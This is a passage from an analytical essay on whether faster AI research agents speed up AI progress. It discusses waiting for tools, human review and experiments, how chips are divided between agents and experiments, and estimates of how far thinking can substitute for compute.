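| 80% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.16 |

The threshold was 0.57 without any waiting. Fast mode is a much worse deal for an agent that waits half the time, because it doubles the cost of every token but the agent finishes only 1.4 times as fast.

The law assumes the agent does nothing useful while it waits. But it can plan its next experiment or switch to another project, so a company loses less research than the table suggests. A project whose steps depend on each other still can't finish any sooner.

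### Tools and ordinary processors

There seem to be no public measurements of how long research agents wait for their tools. In the AgentPerf benchmark, an agent writing 20 tokens a second spends about 88% of its time writing, because the typical tool call takes only a second. Writing 50 times faster would make that agent 7.4 times faster overall (own arithmetic). But AgentPerf caps pauses at five seconds, and an agent that compiles a large program or processes a dataset can wait much longer.

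This is probably the easiest wait to shorten, because most tools run on ordinary processors. Suppose an agent writes for 50 minutes and then runs tests for ten. Writing 50 times faster cuts the total from an hour to 11 minutes, and splitting the tests among ten processors as well cuts it to two (own arithmetic with invented times). Some programs can't be split, but a company that pays for very fast agents should also buy enough processors to keep up with them.

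### Waiting for people

The best evidence on waiting for humans comes from code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting. By April 2026, active developers were submitting about twice as many pull requests each as in early 2025, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

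The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People did more reviewing in total, but the company coped mainly by leaving more of it to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

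After developers adopted AI, their average review time rose by only about 12% (own calculation from the study's regression). The company therefore avoided a long queue, but people checked a smaller share of the changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

Software companies disagree about whether people should review AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Skipping human review is more plausible for code with good tests than for research, where a wrong conclusion may pass every test.

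If people check the work, their checking time limits total output, whether it comes from fast agents or many agents. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to check what an agent produces in eight hours. In an eight-hour workday, the researcher can then check the output of eight agents running day and night. If the agents become ten times faster, the researcher can't keep up with even one (own arithmetic with an invented review time).

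People may also have to do some research tasks themselves, not just check them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. In the model, greater efficiency lets a company get more AI work from the same chips, but only greater capability reduces the share of human-only tasks. Like greater efficiency, greater speed helps only with tasks that AI can already do, so faster agents would still have to wait for people to do the rest.

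### What agents can finish alone

OpenAI's November 2026 report suggests that its agents would often have to wait for help. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. At that rate, an agent would complete five in a row only 2% of the time, if its failures were independent. If each task took the agent half an hour and a person took an hour to respond to each failure, the agent would spend slightly more than half its time waiting, and thinking 50 times faster would make it only 1.9 times faster overall (own arithmetic with invented times).

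Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two from the press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
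| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

In a broader classification, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents are most reliable at monitoring training runs, but higher serial speed helps least there because a faster agent doesn't make the run finish sooner. Speed should help more with technical questions, since the researcher who asked is often waiting for the answer.

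Agents can usually test inference code within minutes, so a fast agent could make several attempts while a slow one makes its first. If each attempt independently had a 25% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 58% of the time (own arithmetic). But repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, and a test may not catch code that works but runs slowly. Retrying is riskier when launching training runs, because a mistake may become visible only after the run has used a lot of chips, so a more capable agent would help more there than a faster one.

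These rates measure only how often agents succeed, not how long they spend thinking or waiting. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning remained rare among the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave agents between January and August.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a Princeton team gave two agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in credits and computing power, and six days. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They had given up their most ambitious goals within the first day, often after testing them on poor data. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Faster agents would probably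 have reached the same bad conclusions sooner.

### Waiting for experiments

The AI research by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much experiments slow agents down. A team of five agents tested about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training for each method. Each agent had no more than 1.6 hours per method on average. If agents waited for their own training to finish, training took at least 31% of that time, and thinking 50 times faster would have made them at most about three times faster overall (own arithmetic).

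Those experiments were very small. Dean estimates that OpenAI's largest training run in 2024 used 100,000 H100s for four months. Faster agents could prepare and analyse such a run more quickly, but the run would still take four months unless they found a more efficient method or the company gave it more chips.

So far, AI agents seem to be helping researchers run more experiments. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI says the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent and with more computing power, so the figures don't show how much the agents contributed. The company expects that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

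### Dividing the chips between agents and experiments

Agents and experiments compete for the same chips. The table shows how Dean expects the leading AI company to divide its computing power in the AI 2027 scenario.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing power in use, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Share for research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
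| Share for running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |

Dean forecasts that by late 2027 experiments will get almost six times as much computing power as the agents that design them, because Dean expects chips for experiments to be scarcer than research labour.

Even with 35%, experiments become scarce relative to thought. Dean's 600,000 copies would each have about 9 H100-equivalents for experiments. His estimates for OpenAI in 2024 imply about 10 per employee, if the company had 1,000 employees. But the copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so for the amount of thinking a person does in an hour, they would have less than a fiftieth of the computing power for experiments that OpenAI's employees had (own arithmetic).

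This is a reason to prefer fewer, faster agents. If the company ran only 60,000 copies, each could have about 90 H100-equivalents. An experiment that needs 350 H100-hours would then take about 4 hours instead of 40, provided it can use the extra chips efficiently (own arithmetic). The company would run no more experiments in total, but each agent would learn from one result before designing its next experiment.

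Whether 6% is the right share depends on how much research benefits from thinking compared with experiments. If research effort is proportional to agents^a × experiments^(1−a), it is greatest when agents get a fraction a of the chips used for both. Dean's split implies that a is about 0.15. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of ordinary research spending in the United States. That would give agents 29% of the company's computing power and experiments only 12% (own arithmetic). The 0.7 is a poor guide to AI research, which uses unusually large amounts of computing power, but Dean's figures are best guesses too.

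Outsiders don't know how companies divide their chips now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Dean puts experiments at only a tenth of the computing power of training runs that year. Part of the difference is probably due to definitions, since Epoch AI counts any training that didn't directly produce a public model as an experiment.

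OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been below 1% at the start (own arithmetic). OpenAI didn't say how large it was after the increase.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimizes its costs uses σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company with enough good thinking can manage with few experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking eventually adds almost nothing without more experiments. When σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

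The table shows what more research labour would do if the chips for experiments stayed the same. It assumes that labour and experiments start with equal weight and leaves out the further loss from a λ below 1 (own arithmetic).

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 4.6 | × 35 |
| 1 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |

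Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with another. In theory σ can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The first model counts computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies bought so much more of it per employee that chips seemed to replace people. The second model counts how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

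The data are too weak to choose between these explanations, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies that research used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The models also treat all researchers as equally good.

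Forethought's researchers expect weaker bottlenecks. The formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 1, so a shortage of experiments slows research but never stops it. The formula gives thinking a weight of 0.7, so 100 times as much cognitive labour produces 25 times as much research effort even if nothing else grows (own arithmetic). The paper argues that AI might do some of the work that counts as non-labour spending today, so 0.7 isn't necessarily too high. It adds that fixed delays of a few years would only postpone rapid progress.

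The formula assumes a σ of 1 from the start, so it doesn't prove that bottlenecks are weak. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also made this common assumption for scientists and computing power, but then tested other values. Some estimates leave out experiments altogether, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) criticises because large-scale experiments probably matter too.

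Experiments could be a strong bottleneck because ideas eventually need expensive tests. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill raised this possibility for Epoch AI in 2025, and Epoch AI's figure of 90% for experiments fits it. Companies presumably wouldn't use so many chips on experiments if careful thought could easily replace them. But the figure is from 2024, when most of the careful thought came from expensive human researchers, so it doesn't show what a company would do with hundreds of thousands of cheap AI agents.

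Better algorithms may also depend on large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who estimate that algorithms improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at large scale, agents with few chips could not reliably find them or benefit much from them. But researchers may have found such improvements because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different ones.

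Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing to know σ by asking how much research productivity rises when models improve. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%. They took the fourfold gain from AI that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

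The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and a gain in people's work raises total research by less because research also needs chips. If labour had half the weight, at σ = 1, a fourfold gain in labour would only double research effort, or about 4% per point (own arithmetic). But the return seems to be rising with newer models, so an average over more than a year may understate it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their paper isn't fully independent of the earlier estimates, since Whitfill and Wu are among its nine authors.

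Companies could settle much of this dispute by running their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and computing power are complements.

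### Spending speed to save experiments

Agents can use their extra thinking time to get more from each experiment. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can do 100 days of human thinking during a two-day training run. It could look for bugs before the next run, check whether an earlier experiment already answers the question, or design one run that tests several ideas. Whitfill and Wu give better design and selection of experiments as the main reason labour might replace computing power. The gain probably shrinks as the agent keeps thinking, because some questions can only be answered by running the test.

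Agents can also start with small tests. Suppose a company has 64 ideas and a full test of each takes 1,000 chip-hours, or 64,000 in total. It could instead test every idea at a hundredth of full size, the best eight at a tenth and the best two at full size. This would take 3,440 chip-hours, about 95% less (own arithmetic). A fast agent shortens the pauses between rounds by interpreting the results and preparing the next tests more quickly.

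This works only if small tests identify the best ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, researchers who can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. The same chips provide more and more useful experiments if agents keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones, but the bottleneck doesn't loosen over time if agents are no better at this than people. Gundlach's results are a reason for caution, because an idea that works only in large models would fail in the first round of small tests.

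Stopping bad runs early saves chips as well. If half of all runs are useless, and agents recognise them after a tenth of the planned time, the company saves 45% of its computing power for experiments (own arithmetic). OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring suggests that agents can already do much of this work, although OpenAI doesn't say how often agents stop a run correctly.

Faster writing can be worth paying for here even though it doesn't speed up the run. Suppose a faulty run occupies 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, and an agent writes 3,000 tokens before it decides to stop the run. This takes a minute at 50 tokens a second and 24 seconds at 125, so the faster decision saves about $200 of chip time. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, fast mode adds less than 50 cents, even if the agent first reads 100,000 tokens of logs.

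More frequent checks would save even more. If the agent checks the run every ten minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for five minutes on average, which costs about $1,700. A second slow agent, checking halfway between the first one's checks, would halve that loss, saving about four times as much as fast mode (own arithmetic throughout).
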